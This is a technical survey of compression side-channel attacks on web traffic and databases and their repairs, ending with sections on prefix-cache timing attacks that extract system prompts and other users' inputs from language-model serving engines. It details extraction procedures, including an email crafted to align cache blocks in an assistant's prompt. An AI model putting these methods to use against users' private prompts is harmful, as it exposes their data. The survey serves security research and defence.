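Attacks on block ciphers need an extra step, because rounding the length up to a whole number of blocks can hide a one-byte difference. The attacker adds filler to the request until one more byte in the response would start a new block. Then only a wrong guess makes the response a block longer.

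### A match that grows by one character

Deduplication matches data in fixed units, such as memory pages or whole files. To read a secret one byte at a time, as in Dedup Est Machina, an attacker had to control where the secret fell within a unit.

LZ77 looks for long repeats of varying length, starting at any position in the last 32 kilobytes, and a repeat of eight characters saves more than one of seven. The attacker doesn't need to know where the secret is on the page or to move it. They only need to know a string of three or more characters right next to it, which is often the public name of a field, such as "canary=" or "sessionid=".

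This requirement protects some pages. Many sites write a token into a form as value="f710...", with a quotation mark between the known text and the secret. To extend the match, the attacker's text has to include the quotation mark, and sites usually convert quotation marks in user input into another form. Gluck and colleagues note that the attacker then needs another place on the page where the injected text appears inside a similar field. Guessing the first three characters of the secret without a known string is possible, but they considered it very error-prone.

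A deduplicating storage service compares Alice's file with Bob's, so Alice can run the test from her own computer, but a web server compresses each response separately. The attacker's text therefore has to get into the victim's own message, which is why CRIME and BREACH need the victim's browser to send the requests. Because a guess doesn't affect how later responses are compressed, the attacker can repeat it as often as necessary and average the results.

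### Measuring length from inside the browser

Eavesdropping on the victim's network was the hardest condition to meet. Later attacks instead used a script in the victim's browser to time responses, so anyone who could get the victim to open a web page could try them.

Be'ery and Shulman took the first step in 2013 with an attack called TIME. An extra byte usually adds almost nothing to the time a message takes to arrive. But when a computer sends a long message, it sends a few packets and waits for the receiver to confirm them before sending more. If the attacker pads the message until it just fits into the first group of packets, a single extra byte delays it by a full round trip over the network.

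Be'ery and Shulman found that on Windows the sender waited after two packets. Their script sent requests to cnn.com with a meaningless parameter of either 2,588 or 2,589 bytes. They took the shortest time for each length, since network delays can only add to it. The shorter request took 312 milliseconds and the longer one 458.

In a separate demonstration, they recovered the email address of a logged-in Google user from the length of compressed responses. The Google Scholar page they attacked displayed both the user's address and a name taken from the request. They guessed the address backwards from "@gmail.com", which works because a match can grow at either end. In one round, 25 of the 27 candidate characters gave a response of 10,218 bytes, another wrong one gave 10,217 and the right one gave 10,216. They had timed requests and measured the length of responses, but left timing responses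 to future work.

*HEIST* (Vanhoef and Van Goethem, 2016) showed how a script in the browser can use timing to learn about a response's size without observing network traffic. Web servers typically send the first ten packets of a response, about 14,600 bytes in all, before they wait for confirmation. One standard browser function notifies the script when the first byte of a response arrives, even if the response comes from another website and the script may not read it. Another reports when the response is complete. The two moments are about a millisecond apart if the response fitted into the first ten packets, and a round trip apart if it did not.

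This test gives only a yes or no, but if the page repeats text from the request, the script can find the page's exact length. It varies the length of the repeated text until it finds the longest that still fits in 14,600 bytes. Subtracting that length and the length of the predictable headers from 14,600 leaves the length of the rest of the page. Each test halves the range of possible lengths, so 14 requests are enough. Browsers open up to six connections to a site at once, so the script can run six tests in parallel and search nearly three times as fast.

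The attack also works on longer pages because a server sends more packets at once as the receiver confirms earlier ones. If the script first requests something that takes four packets, the server will send 14 packets at once for the next response.

Once a script can get exact response lengths, any website a victim visits could run BREACH. The attack still depends on the browser attaching the victim's cookies to requests sent by another site's page. *CVE-2016-7153*, the entry for HEIST in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists this browser setting as a condition.

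### Timing the decompression

CRIME and its successors all depended on the length of compressed data sent over a network, even when they inferred that length from timing. Martin Schwarzl and Daniel Gruss, who had read merged memory pages over the internet, next looked for a leak in data that never leaves the server. Many systems keep data compressed in memory or on disk and decompress it on request. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks on Memory Compression* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) showed that decompression time can reveal a secret.

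Their attacker stores text that an application compresses together with a secret, then reads the text back and times the response. In a first test with zlib, a widely used DEFLATE library, they placed a six-character secret and a guess in the same four-kilobyte page. Decompression with the correct guess was on average 71.5 nanoseconds faster than with the next fastest of the eight guesses. This difference was enough to identify the correct guess in all 100 runs on the same machine, but far too small to detect over a network.

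They therefore wrote a program, Comprezzor, that generates many arrangements of data around a guess, keeps those that produce the largest time differences, and varies them further. For zlib it found an arrangement with a difference of about 71,500 nanoseconds, a thousand times larger. The difference arises because zlib stores data that does not compress unchanged, so decompressing it is a simple copy. In this arrangement, a right guess leaves only incompressible data after it, which zlib stores unchanged. A wrong guess leaves enough repetition for zlib to compress the rest, which then takes much longer to decode.

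The PostgreSQL database uses a different threshold, storing a large value in compressed form only if that saves at least 25 percent of the space. Comprezzor found an arrangement in which the right guess just reaches 25 percent and every wrong one falls just short. Here the right guess makes the response slower, because only then does the database have to decompress the value. In both systems, a rule meant to save time turned a match one character longer into a large delay.

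Schwarzl and colleagues tested the first two attacks in the table on a server more than 1,000 kilometers away. Each secret had six characters, all capital letters or digits.

| Target | Attacker's position | Time per character |
|---|---|---|
| Web application that stores data in memcached | Over the internet | 5.3 minutes |
| Web application with a PostgreSQL database | Over the internet | 3.0 minutes |
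| Compressed memory in Linux | On the same computer | 10 seconds |

The compression attack on PostgreSQL reads about 20 characters an hour. Schwarzl's earlier attack on merged memory read 1.5 bytes an hour from a database, over a local network and with an unusually fast scanner. The compression attack is faster mainly because it does not wait for a scanner to find matching pages.

The Linux attack targeted ZRAM, which compresses idle memory pages instead of moving them to disk. Fedora and ChromeOS turned it on by default. ZRAM works without the application's involvement, so a program can be vulnerable even if its developers never chose to compress anything. In 100 trials with random secrets, the attack recovered 90 secrets exactly and narrowed nine others to at most four candidates each. In the paper's 2023 version, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues also used JavaScript in Chrome to read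 memory addresses through ZRAM.

The attacks on memcached and PostgreSQL used real storage software, but the researchers wrote the web applications themselves and made them store the secret, preceded by the known string "cookie=", next to the user's data. The results therefore show how fast data can leak, but not how many applications combine data this way. Schwarzl and colleagues note that a database field holding a JSON document could do so if different people supply different parts of it, and that nothing warns developers against this.

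### Reading an encrypted database from its file size

In *DBREACH*, Hogan, Michalevsky and Eskandarian attacked MariaDB, MySQL and MongoDB with both compression and encryption of stored data turned on. Their attacker can add and change rows in a database table but cannot read other people's rows. The attacker must also be able to see the size of the table's file, which an intruder on the server could do without the encryption key.

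File size is a much coarser measure than the length of a web page. MariaDB compresses each 16-kilobyte page of a table separately, and the file grows or shrinks only in steps of several kilobytes. A match that is one character longer normally has no visible effect, so the attacker first has to adjust the table until a change that small is enough to change the file size.

1. The attacker adds rows of random filler until the file grows.
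2. They overwrite the start of the first filler row with a guess.
3. They replace the remaining random filler with a repeated character, one byte at a time, until the file shrinks again.
4. The number of bytes they had to replace is the guess's score. The better the guess matches existing data, the fewer bytes it takes.

To find out whether a string is in the table, the attacker compares its score with the scores of two other strings of the same length. One is random and almost certainly absent, and the other comes from the attacker's own filler, so it is present. In MariaDB, the test took under two seconds per guess and was right more than 90 percent of the time for random strings, until the page was nearly full. It was less accurate for English words and email addresses, where a wrong guess often shares parts with real entries.

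Reading an unknown string is much slower. The attacker needs at least three known characters next to the string, tries every possible next character and keeps the one with the lowest score. The scores are so noisy that Hogan and colleagues repeated the measurements 30 times, which took about ten minutes per character. One wrong character also makes the guesses after it unreliable. If each character is right with probability q, all n characters are right with probability qⁿ, so a 95 percent chance of reading ten characters correctly requires q to be about 99.5 percent. With MariaDB's default compression, the attack reached that level for random ten-character strings, which take about 100 minutes each. For 20-character strings, it recovered 72 percent of the text on average before the first mistake.

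DBREACH requires some of the alignment that web attacks avoid, because the attacker's rows must be on the same page as the victim's. The attacker must therefore either act soon after the victim's data arrives or scatter rows through the table in advance. Hogan and colleagues attacked the last, partly empty page and set the database to write every change to disk immediately. Less frequent writes would slow the attack proportionally but would not make it less accurate.

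A page can also hold deleted rows, because the database leaves the old data in place until it needs the space, and compresses it with the rest of the page. *G-DBREACH Attacks*, by Bourassa, Michalevsky and Eskandarian, extends the method to these rows, so an attacker may be able to recover data that was deleted before the attack began.

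## Which repairs to compression held

Browser makers ended CRIME by switching off the compression it exploited. BREACH exploited the compression of web pages, which saves website operators too much traffic to give up. After 13 years, there is still no general fix for BREACH. Web developers have instead tried to hide the length of pages, disguise secrets, or keep secrets away from the compressor. Protocol designers replaced one compressor with a design that matches only whole values.

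### Removing compression from TLS

TLS used compression only if both ends of a connection agreed to it. *Protecting Encrypted Cookies from Compression Side-Channel Attacks* (Alawatugoda, Stebila and Boyd, 2015) reports that 7.2 percent of websites still offered TLS compression in December 2014. No major browser still used it.

TLS 1.3 removed the option to compress traffic. In earlier versions, a client opened a connection by listing the compression methods it supported. The current text of the standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), keeps this list but requires it to be a single zero byte, the old code for no compression. A server that receives anything else from a TLS 1.3 client must abort the connection, so an administrator cannot bring compression back with a careless setting. TLS 1.3 has an extension for compressing certificates, but a server's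 certificate is public and contains no text from an attacker.

Older versions of TLS can still negotiate compression if the software at both ends supports it. GnuTLS, a widely used library, dropped all support in version 3.6.0 because compression had made several attacks possible, according to its documentation (*Compression algorithms and the record layer*).

This repair cost very little, because most large sites already compressed their pages before handing them to TLS.

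It also applied only to TLS. *Crossing the Streams* (2026) describes how to recover text from SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH can carry several channels over one encrypted connection and compress them together, so text in one channel can match text in another. Members of the OpenSSH mailing list had discussed compression attacks in 2014 but had not considered channels that share a connection.

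### Why web servers kept compressing

Alawatugoda and colleagues compressed the home pages of the ten most popular websites with gzip, which shrank their total size from 2.34 megabytes to 424 kilobytes. Turning compression off would therefore have multiplied the traffic by 5.5. Feisty Duck's *issues with http compression* describes the choice in terms of performance and money, and concludes that "the world decided to leave it on". In 2013, the developers of the web framework Django responded to BREACH by advising users, in effect, to stop using gzip, but they later looked for better answers.

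CERT/CC's vulnerability notice, *BREACH vulnerability in compressed HTTPS* (2013), listed workarounds but no practical solution. CERT/CC gave the flaw a base severity score of 2.6 out of 10, partly because the attack is complicated to set up. In August 2026, Gluck, Harris and Prado's website, *SSL, Gone in 30 Seconds*, still stated that they knew of no "clean, effective, practical solution".

New software still appears without protection. Aikido's *github.com/basecamp/thruster is vulnerable to BREACH Attacks* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Basecamp's web proxy, Thruster, had only just gained a defense in version 0.1.17. Encryption Consulting's *What Are Compression Side-Channel Attacks?* (2024), updated in August 2026, describes BREACH as still exploitable on sites that repeat user input next to an unchanging secret.

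One change to browsers has made the attack harder without changing compression. BREACH needs the victim's browser to attach a login cookie to requests that another site's page triggers. Dimitris Karakostas and Dionysis Zindros, who extended BREACH in 2016, argued in a passage forwarded by Hodges (2016) that most web applications don't need this. A site can now mark its cookies as SameSite, which tells the browser to leave them out of such requests. Browser makers mainly wanted the flag to stop forged commands, but it also breaks BREACH, according to CIO's *HTTP compression continues to put encrypted communications at risk*. Without the cookie, the server returns a logged-out page, which doesn't contain the victim's secret.

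Not every site can use the flag. Include Security's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking Exploitation in 2025* (2025), an article on a different attack, notes that login services often work across several sites and so have to set their cookies to SameSite=None, which restores the old behavior. The flag also does nothing against attacks that involve no browser, such as those on compressed databases.

### Padding pages by a random amount

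To obscure the page length that the attacker learns from, the server could add a random number of bytes to each response. Gluck and colleagues expected this to slow the attack only slightly, because the attacker can repeat a request and average the lengths.

Palacios, Fariña Fernández-Portillo and colleagues (2022), in *HTB*, proposed random padding again under the name Heal-the-BREACH. The header of a gzip file can hold a file name, which browsers ignore. Their modified gzip library adds a made-up name of random length, so each response grows by 1 to 10 bytes, with every number equally likely. Web pages need no changes, and traffic for a compressed page of 1,570 bytes rises by about 0.3 percent.

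Suppose the compressed page has 1,499 bytes when a guess is right and 1,500 when it is wrong. A response of 1,505 bytes could then come from either. If the padding takes each value from 1 to n with equal probability, its standard deviation is

σ = √((n² − 1) / 12),

which is 2.87 bytes for n = 10. The average length of N responses has a standard error of σ/√N. This is 0.29 bytes after 100 requests and 0.13 after 508. At that point the average lies within a quarter of a byte of its true value 95 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to tell 1,499 from 1,500.

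Averaging out ten times the padding range requires a hundred times as many requests, because σ grows in proportion to n and the error shrinks only with the square root of N. A better method for the attacker is to repeat a request and keep the shortest response, as Be'ery and Shulman did with network delays, because padding can only make a response longer. With n = 10, each response has a one-in-ten chance of getting the minimum padding, so 44 responses have a 99 percent chance of including at least one with the minimum.

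| Padding range | Average padding | Requests per length, averaging | Requests per length, keeping the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 bytes | 5.5 bytes | 508 | 44 |
| 1 to 100 bytes | 50.5 bytes | about 51,000 | 459 |
| 1 to 1,000 bytes | 500.5 bytes | about 5.1 million | 4,603 |

Palacios and colleagues tested the averaging attack on a copy of the Outlook Web Access page that BREACH had targeted. Without padding, their program found a 32-character token in 1 minute 45 seconds with 1,216 requests. With padding, the same program failed completely. A version that repeated each request 508 times recovered the whole token with 633,984 requests in 979 minutes, or about 16 hours. An attacker who kept the shortest response to each repeated request, instead of averaging, would need about 53,500 requests, plus some repeats to correct errors.

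These times depend on the speed of the test program, which sent about 11 requests a second. CERT/CC reports that a browser can send 4,000 requests in under 30 seconds. At that rate, the averaging attack would take about 80 minutes and the shortest-response attack about seven.

Palacios and colleagues call their method, Heal-the-BREACH, very effective, mainly because nearly a million requests for one token is obviously an attack, which monitoring software can block. That argument is sound as long as somebody is monitoring, but it is weaker for an attack of 53,500 requests than for one of 633,984. The BREACH website also calls the method very effective, although it ranks random padding sixth out of seven repairs, just above limits on the number of requests. Django's developers added the method to their existing protection for tokens.

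*Differentially Private Compression and the Sensitivity of LZ77* (2025) compares Heal-the-BREACH with differential privacy, which requires that changing a small part of the input barely changes the probability of any output, here the length of the compressed file. Heal-the-BREACH does not necessarily meet this standard, and it adds far less padding than a rigorous guarantee for LZ77 would need. Even a differentially private length would leak more with every repeated request.

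Harnik and colleagues' secret thresholds for cloud storage withstood repeated uploads because the server fixed each file's threshold once. Computing a web page's padding from its content and a secret key would not give the same protection, because the attacker controls part of the page and can change a few irrelevant characters to get a new amount of padding each time, then average the results. Averaging also limits the protection from random delays in language model responses.

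### Giving the secret a new form each time

BREACH works only if the secret appears in the same form in every response. Gluck and colleagues describe a method, which they credit to Tom Berson, for changing that form without changing the secret's value. For each response, the server generates a random value P of the same length as the secret S and puts P in the page, followed by P ⊕ S, the bitwise exclusive-or of the two.

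In the published BREACH example, the secret begins with d634. If the server draws 5a1c, the page contains 5a1c8c28. If it draws e07b for the next response, the page contains e07b364f. When the browser sends either value back, the server XORs the two halves and gets d634. A guess that matches part of one response doesn't help the attacker with the next, because the value there is new.

Masking works well for tokens that stop forged requests. The browser only has to return the token, so it can handle the masked version without any changes. Django has masked these tokens since 2016. A masked token is twice as long and doesn't compress, but a random token would hardly compress anyway.

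Unlike tokens, ordinary text has to be readable, so if a server masked a customer's email address or bank balance, the page would need a script to unmask it before display. Masking would also remove the repetition that made the text worth compressing. Palacios and colleagues note that masking tools can break a page if they mistake other data for a token. They describe a related system called CTX, which labels each piece of data with its origin and transforms it so that pieces from different origins don't compress against each other. A script on the page reverses the transformation, so CTX does not work inside a page's own scripts or for data formats such as JSON, which cannot carry instructions for reversing it.

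### Keeping secrets out of the compressor

A server can also compress everything except the secrets. A filter replaces each secret in the page with a fixed marker. The server compresses the remaining text, adds the uncompressed secrets and encrypts everything together. The receiver reverses these steps.

Alawatugoda and colleagues analyzed such designs by assuming an attacker who can have any text placed before and after a secret, as often as they like, and who sees the length of each encrypted result. They defined three levels of protection.

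- **Cookie recovery:** the attacker cannot work out the whole secret.
- **Random cookie indistinguishability:** given two randomly chosen secrets, the attacker cannot tell which one the message contains.
- **Chosen cookie indistinguishability:** the attacker cannot tell even when they pick the two candidates themselves.

Each level implies the ones above it in the list. The chosen-cookie level rules out a membership test for the secret. The cookie-recovery level only rules out full extraction, so a design that meets it could still let an attacker confirm a guess or learn a few characters. All three levels cover only the secret, because a compressor that saves space on the rest of the page must reveal something about how repetitive that text is.

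Alawatugoda and colleagues proved that separating secrets reaches the strongest level, provided that the filter is safe. A filter is safe if swapping one secret for another of equal length never changes the text sent to the compressor or the length of the part left uncompressed, whatever the attacker writes around the secret. Telling two such secrets apart is then as hard as breaking the encryption.

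One repair is a filter that removes every quoted value after "value=" in a page's HTML, where many sites put their tokens. In tests, it barely reduced the savings from compression. The table shows sizes in bytes for four of the ten home pages, and the average for all ten. Its last column is for a compressor with a fixed dictionary.

| Home page | Uncompressed | gzip | Secrets separated, then gzip | Fixed dictionary |
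|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 145,599 | 41,455 | 41,502 | 117,794 |
| YouTube | 467,928 | 41,813 | 41,893 | 181,676 |
| Facebook | 48,226 | 13,785 | 15,863 | 35,036 |
| Twitter | 57,777 | 12,520 | 16,618 | 39,712 |
| Average compression, all ten | 1 | 5.42 times | 5.20 times | 1.55 times |

Twitter's page grew by a third compared with ordinary gzip, but the ten pages together grew by only 2.6 percent.

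Finding every secret is difficult. HTML also allows values without quotation marks, and an attacker can fool a filter that tries to catch those. If the page contains value=OWT4NmQl and the attacker inserts "value=" right before it, the filter treats "value=value" as the secret and leaves the real one to be compressed. The tested filter would also have missed the token in the original BREACH demonstration, which was part of a link. Other secrets have no recognizable form. Alawatugoda and colleagues ask whether the book titles in a shop's search results should count as secret, and conclude that only developers can settle this, by marking sensitive data explicitly.

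SafeDeflate, a later tool, does not match any string made up of characters that could occur in a secret, as Palacios and colleagues describe it. It needs no list of secrets, but its compression can be up to 146 percent worse than that of ordinary DEFLATE, even if secrets use only hexadecimal digits. Debreach, also a later tool, by Paulsen and colleagues, analyzes the application's code to find where sensitive data enters a page and excludes that data from LZ77. It compresses better than SafeDeflate, but its protection depends on how complete the analysis is.

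Gluck and colleagues suggest serving secrets in a separate file that never contains user input. They consider this a complete but tedious solution, since a developer may have to rebuild much of an existing application.

### A dictionary that does not adapt

LZ77 looks for repeats within the page. A fixed-dictionary compressor looks for strings from a list that the designer chose in advance. With the dictionary "cookierecoveryattack" and a word length of four, "recover the cookie" becomes "7ver the 1ie", where 7 and 1 are the positions of "reco" and "cook" in the dictionary. The attacker's guess cannot match the secret because the compressor never compares the two.

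Some information still leaks at the edges of the secret. Suppose the dictionary contains 1234567890ABCDEF and the attacker can place text directly before a hexadecimal secret. They try 890, 90A, 0AB and so on. If the secret begins with B, placing 90A before it makes 90AB, which is in the dictionary, so the message shrinks. The attacker learns the first character this way, and perhaps the second, but each further one is much less likely. The end of the secret leaks in the same way.

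Alawatugoda and colleagues' proof offers only the weakest level of protection, against recovery of the whole secret. For a random 16-byte secret and a dictionary of 4,000 four-byte words, the chance of recovery is at most about 1 in 2⁶⁴, compared with 1 in 2¹²⁸ for a blind guess. This bound is about the same as if the attacker already knew four bytes at each end of the secret and had to guess the other eight.

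With this repair, the ten pages took up 3.7 times as much space as with gzip, even though the researchers had built the dictionary from those same pages. A site that had to serve new pages with an old dictionary would probably save less space.

### Matching only whole header values

CRIME also worked against SPDY, Google's experimental protocol for faster websites, which compressed request headers with DEFLATE. Headers accompany each request with information such as the cookie and the name of the browser, and they hardly change from one request to the next. The designers of HTTP/2, SPDY's successor, wanted to keep the savings from compressing headers, so they wrote a new compressor for headers only, which *HPACK* (Peon and Ruellan, 2015) defines.

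Each header field has a name and a value. HPACK uses a static table of 61 common fields, which is the same for everybody, and a dynamic table of fields that the connection has carried recently. For each field, the sender does one of the following.

1. If a table contains the same name and the same value, it sends the entry's number.
2. Otherwise it writes out the value, and the name too unless a table already has it. It may add the field to the dynamic table for later requests.

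In HPACK, the match unit is an entire value, so a guess at a cookie saves space only if all of it is correct. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly guess a long random token. Alignment probing does not help, because each unit covers exactly one value, whatever its length. The HTTP Working Group's slides, *HPACK Security Considerations*, claim that the design "thwarts CRIME".

Peon and Ruellan are more careful and write that HPACK mitigates such attacks without completely preventing them. A value is still at risk if an attacker can guess all of it at once. If a header held a four-digit code, someone who could add headers to the same connection and see their compressed lengths would find the code in at most 10,000 tries. The attack requires that two parties who don't trust each other share a connection, which happens when a proxy combines requests from several customers or a browser sends requests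 for pages from different sites over one connection.

HPACK also uses a Huffman code to shorten the values it writes out, and the resulting lengths reveal a little about those values. The code is fixed, so the attacker's text doesn't affect it. The hexadecimal digits 0, 1, 2, a, c and e take five bits and the others six, and the sender rounds the total up to whole bytes. A token of 32 hexadecimal digits takes between 20 and 24 bytes. Only five lengths are possible, so the size reveals at most 2.3 of the token's 128 bits on average.

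A sender can give values more protection by writing them out and marking them as never to be indexed. Any proxy that forwards the request must also obey the mark, since compressing the value again would undo the protection. Peon and Ruellan suggest using the mark for cookies, login credentials and short values that are easy to guess. They see little reason to protect the browser's name, which every site receives anyway. *Crossing the Streams* notes that QPACK, the version for HTTP/3, has the same option.

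Peon and Ruellan describe an ideal solution that would protect even guessable values. The sender would record who added each entry to the table and let only that party's later requests match it. A few harmless entries, such as the list of compression formats a browser accepts, could be public. VMware uses salts to enforce the same rule for memory pages.

A sender that cannot tell who wrote a header could instead count the different values it sees for each field and, after many, stop comparing that field with the table. It would stop sooner for short values. Deleting the entry would not be enough, because a hostile page can make the browser load an image from the target site, and that request puts the cookie back into the table.

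HPACK protects only headers. HTTP/2 servers still compress the pages themselves with gzip or similar formats, so BREACH works as it did before.

### Sharing dictionaries between responses

*Compression Dictionary Transport*, published in September 2025 as RFC 9842, reduces downloads further by letting a browser reuse a file it already has as a dictionary for the next one. In an example from its editors, Meenan and Weiss, a browser downloads version 1 of a site's program code, which is 100 kilobytes compressed, and the server labels it as a dictionary for later versions. When the browser requests version 2, it sends the dictionary's SHA-256 hash, and the server replies with about one kilobyte of differences.

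Dictionaries are dangerous because they extend the text that the compressor searches for matches. If a site used a page containing a secret as a dictionary, the attacker's text on a later page could match that secret.

Handte (2019) had collected such risks in an unfinished draft, *Security Considerations Regarding Compression Dictionaries*. He advised designers to keep each dictionary within one privacy domain, since a browser that offered a bank's dictionary to another site would reveal that its user had an account with the bank. He left open whether a fixed, public dictionary could also leak the text it compresses. Alawatugoda and colleagues had already shown that it can leak text at the edges of a secret, and Meenan and Weiss warn that compressing secret cookies with a public dictionary leaks information about them.

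RFC 9842 therefore limits who can share a dictionary with the following rules.

- A dictionary applies only to files from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port.
- The page that requests the files must have permission to read both the dictionary and the compressed response in full. Otherwise the browser must reject the response.
- Browsers must store dictionaries at least as separately as cookies and delete them whenever they delete cookies. Otherwise, a site could give each visitor a different dictionary and recognize them by its hash.
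- Browsers and servers may use dictionaries only over encrypted connections.

These rules keep one site's dictionaries away from another site's pages, but they do not separate the people whose text appears on the same site. Meenan and Weiss leave that to the server, which they say should turn compression off when any part of a page comes from a source it does not control, and should guard its dictionaries as carefully as its pages. They also describe how a server can use browser headers to recognize requests triggered by another site's page and answer them without a dictionary. A site that shows a visitor's comment next to a customer's token still has to identify the token on its own, as it did in 2013.

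## Where prefix caching matches the earlier cases and where it differs

A prefix cache shares a feature with each of the three older systems. An attacker can extend known text step by step, as in compression. Many engines match only whole blocks, as page merging matches only whole pages. A failed test leaves the tested text in the cache, as a finished upload leaves a copy in cloud storage. The table compares all four systems, covering only cloud storage that skips uploads and the kind of compression that CRIME and BREACH attacked.

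| | Merged memory | Cloud storage | Compression | Prefix cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match unit | A page of 4,096 bytes | A whole file or a large chunk | Three characters, then one at a time | A block of tokens, or one token in SGLang |
| What the attacker observes | A slow write | An upload that the server skips | A shorter encrypted message | A faster first token, an earlier reply or a reported count of cached tokens |
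| Position the attacker needs | A program or web page on the same computer, or a way to store data in a server's memory | An account with the service | A page in the victim's browser and usually a view of the victim's traffic | An account with the service, or with an application that uses it |
| Whether a probe changes the state | Yes, but the attacker can set up the test again | Only if the upload finishes | No | Yes, the cache keeps the probe's text |
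| How long the evidence lasts | While the page stays unchanged in memory | Months or longer | While the secret stays the same | About five minutes to 24 hours |

### Extending a match from a known start

In BREACH, an attacker who knew that a page contained "canary=" could find the next character, add it to the known text and repeat. A prefix cache allows the same procedure if the known text is the start of the prompt. Someone who knows that a prompt begins with "Imagine you are" can try possible next words, and the right one produces a longer match.

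PromptPeek, the attack that Wu and colleagues built against SGLang, works this way but does not measure time. The version of SGLang they attacked served the waiting requests with the most cached tokens first, so the attacker could tell from the order of the replies which guess had one more matching token. One cached token saves well under a millisecond, but the queue turned that small difference into a visible change in order. PostgreSQL's 25 percent threshold similarly magnified the effect of one matching character.

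SGLang no longer orders its queue this way by default. Sun and Xiao list it among the engines that serve waiting requests in order of arrival, so PromptPeek's signal applies to older versions.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured the time to first token instead, so their attack did not depend on queue order. They targeted the system prompt, the hidden instructions an application puts at the start of every conversation. The target chatbot ran a 70-billion-parameter model on SGLang, and the attacker reached it over a local network. Timing one extra token once detected 88 percent of hits, with a 10 percent false alarm rate. Ten timings per guess raised detection to 99 percent and cut false alarms to 0.3 percent, increasing the advantage from 0.78 to about 0.99.

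Each of the ten timings compared the guess with a prompt that was sure to miss, so a guess took 20 requests. The attacker needed 5.57 guesses on average for each token recovered, or about 111 requests. Among 200 system prompts, the 50 most successful attempts recovered only 17.9 tokens on average, and the longest recovered stretch was 81 tokens. The attacker gave up on a token after 80 wrong guesses, which ended the reconstruction because the text after a missing token can't be tested.

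### Completing a whole block

In vLLM, guessing the next word correctly saves no computation until the whole block matches. The attacker faces the same constraint as Barresi and colleagues, who could find a random address only by reproducing the entire memory page that contained it. That was feasible because the rest of the page was predictable, and prompts built from a template are predictable in the same way.

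In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked a medical consultation service they had set up on vLLM with 16-token blocks. Patients filled in six fields, including age, gender, disease history and symptoms, and the application inserted the answers into a fixed prompt. The attacker guessed the fields in order and estimated from the delay how many blocks had matched. For prompts of 1,600 tokens, the estimate was exactly right 87 percent of the time. An error of one block seldom mattered, because a field usually covered several blocks. The application also padded the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters, which meant the attacker did not have to guess where the next field began.

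The six fields had more than 2 × 10⁴² possible combinations, but the attacker could learn which answers go together from 16,276 example records. With unlimited time and memory, the most successful method recovered every field in 49 percent of cases, after about 500,000 attempts on average. Zheng and colleagues then imposed limits modeled on commercial services of 2024, with five minutes per attack, 5,000 requests a minute and cache space for 250,000 tokens. Under these limits, the best method recovered the complete form in 12.5 percent of cases, with about 1,100 attempts. One method recovered the disease history alone in 62 percent of cases. Some of the test records came from the same collection as the examples, and a language model wrote the others, so real patients may be harder to predict.

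Block sizes differ among services. Zheng and colleagues reported 128 tokens for OpenAI and 64 for DeepSeek in 2024, compared with 16 in their own tests on vLLM.

Alignment probing, which defeated the large match unit of merged memory, is harder with prefix caching but possible in principle. The attacker would have to place text of adjustable length before the secret in the victim's prompt. A stranger could do this by emailing an assistant that reads incoming email ahead of its owner's private notes. If the stranger knew the rest of the prompt up to the secret, they could choose the email's length so that the next block contained only one unknown token. They would also need the assistant to process the same notes again behind emails of different lengths, just as Dedup Est Machina needed the program to store its secret repeatedly.

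### A probe that stays behind

In the deduplication attack, Alice could search for Bob's bank letter every night because she sent only hashes and disconnected before uploading anything. An attacker probing a prompt cache has to wait for the first token to learn whether a prompt hits, and by then the engine has stored the missing blocks. Repeating a wrong guess would hit those blocks, so the attacker cannot average out noise that way.

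In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to extract prompts from commercial services. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and they could not repeat a measurement without hitting the cache entry left by their own earlier probe. A single wrong token also prevented them from recovering any token after it. They did not rule out extraction, and they expected it to be easier when the attacker knows the prompt template.

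The earlier attacks kept their own probes from spoiling later measurements, but their methods do not work everywhere. PromptPeek rarely needed to repeat a guess, because the order of the replies was a clear signal. Song and colleagues emptied the cache between measurements by filling it with unrelated requests. That worked because their target was a system prompt, which the attacker could put back into the cache at any time by using the chatbot. In CRIME, the attacker's script could likewise make the victim's browser send the secret again. An attacker cannot resend an ordinary user's question, so emptying the cache deletes the question along with the probes.

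Gu and colleagues considered the attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to threaten real services because it ran without internet delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect and had to clear the cache. Sun and Xiao's later membership test avoids most of these conditions. It infers the result of a single probe from the requests queued behind it. When they replayed recorded production traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity, the test reached an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. However, it can only confirm a text that the attacker already suspects.

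Probes left in the cache can help the attacker. SGLang evicts the least recently used entries first. PromptPeek's wrong guesses entered the cache after the victim's prompt, so if one had been evicted, the victim's prompt probably had been too, and the attacker switched to another target.

### Text in the middle of a prompt

BREACH needed only a few known characters right beside the secret. An attacker probing a prefix cache must supply everything that came before the secret in the victim's prompt, exactly as the victim sent it, because each block's key includes the key of the block before it. For example, the attacker cannot test the words "account number 4471" without the text before them.

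Having to know all the text before a secret may not hinder an attacker who uses the same application as the victim, because that text is a template they share. In free conversation it is an obstacle, since the attacker can't recover a private detail in the fifth sentence before recovering the first four. In Kelsey's compression attack, by contrast, the attacker could find fragments of a PIN in any order and join them where they overlapped.

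This protection comes from the design of the keys, and some newer systems lack it. To save more work, they reuse the stored tensors of a passage, such as a retrieved document, wherever it appears in a prompt. Song and colleagues mention two such systems, which they did not test, and warn that more sophisticated reuse could increase the leak. If users shared a cache of this kind, an outsider could test for the document without knowing the question that came before it.

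### A language model as the guesser

The formula (n/m) × Aᵐ overestimates the number of guesses needed for ordinary language, because the attacker can use a language model to rank likely next tokens. That model only needs to split text into tokens the same way the target does. Providers often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills.

Wu and colleagues measured how many guesses PromptPeek needed on three collections of prompts.

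| Prompts | Recovered in full, nothing known | Guesses per token, nothing known | Recovered in full, template known | Guesses per token, template known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short instructions | 899 | 172 | 997 | 50 |
| 153 role-playing prompts | 120 | 126 | 151 | 68 |
| 180 prompts from a marketplace | 56 | 212 | 170 | 132 |

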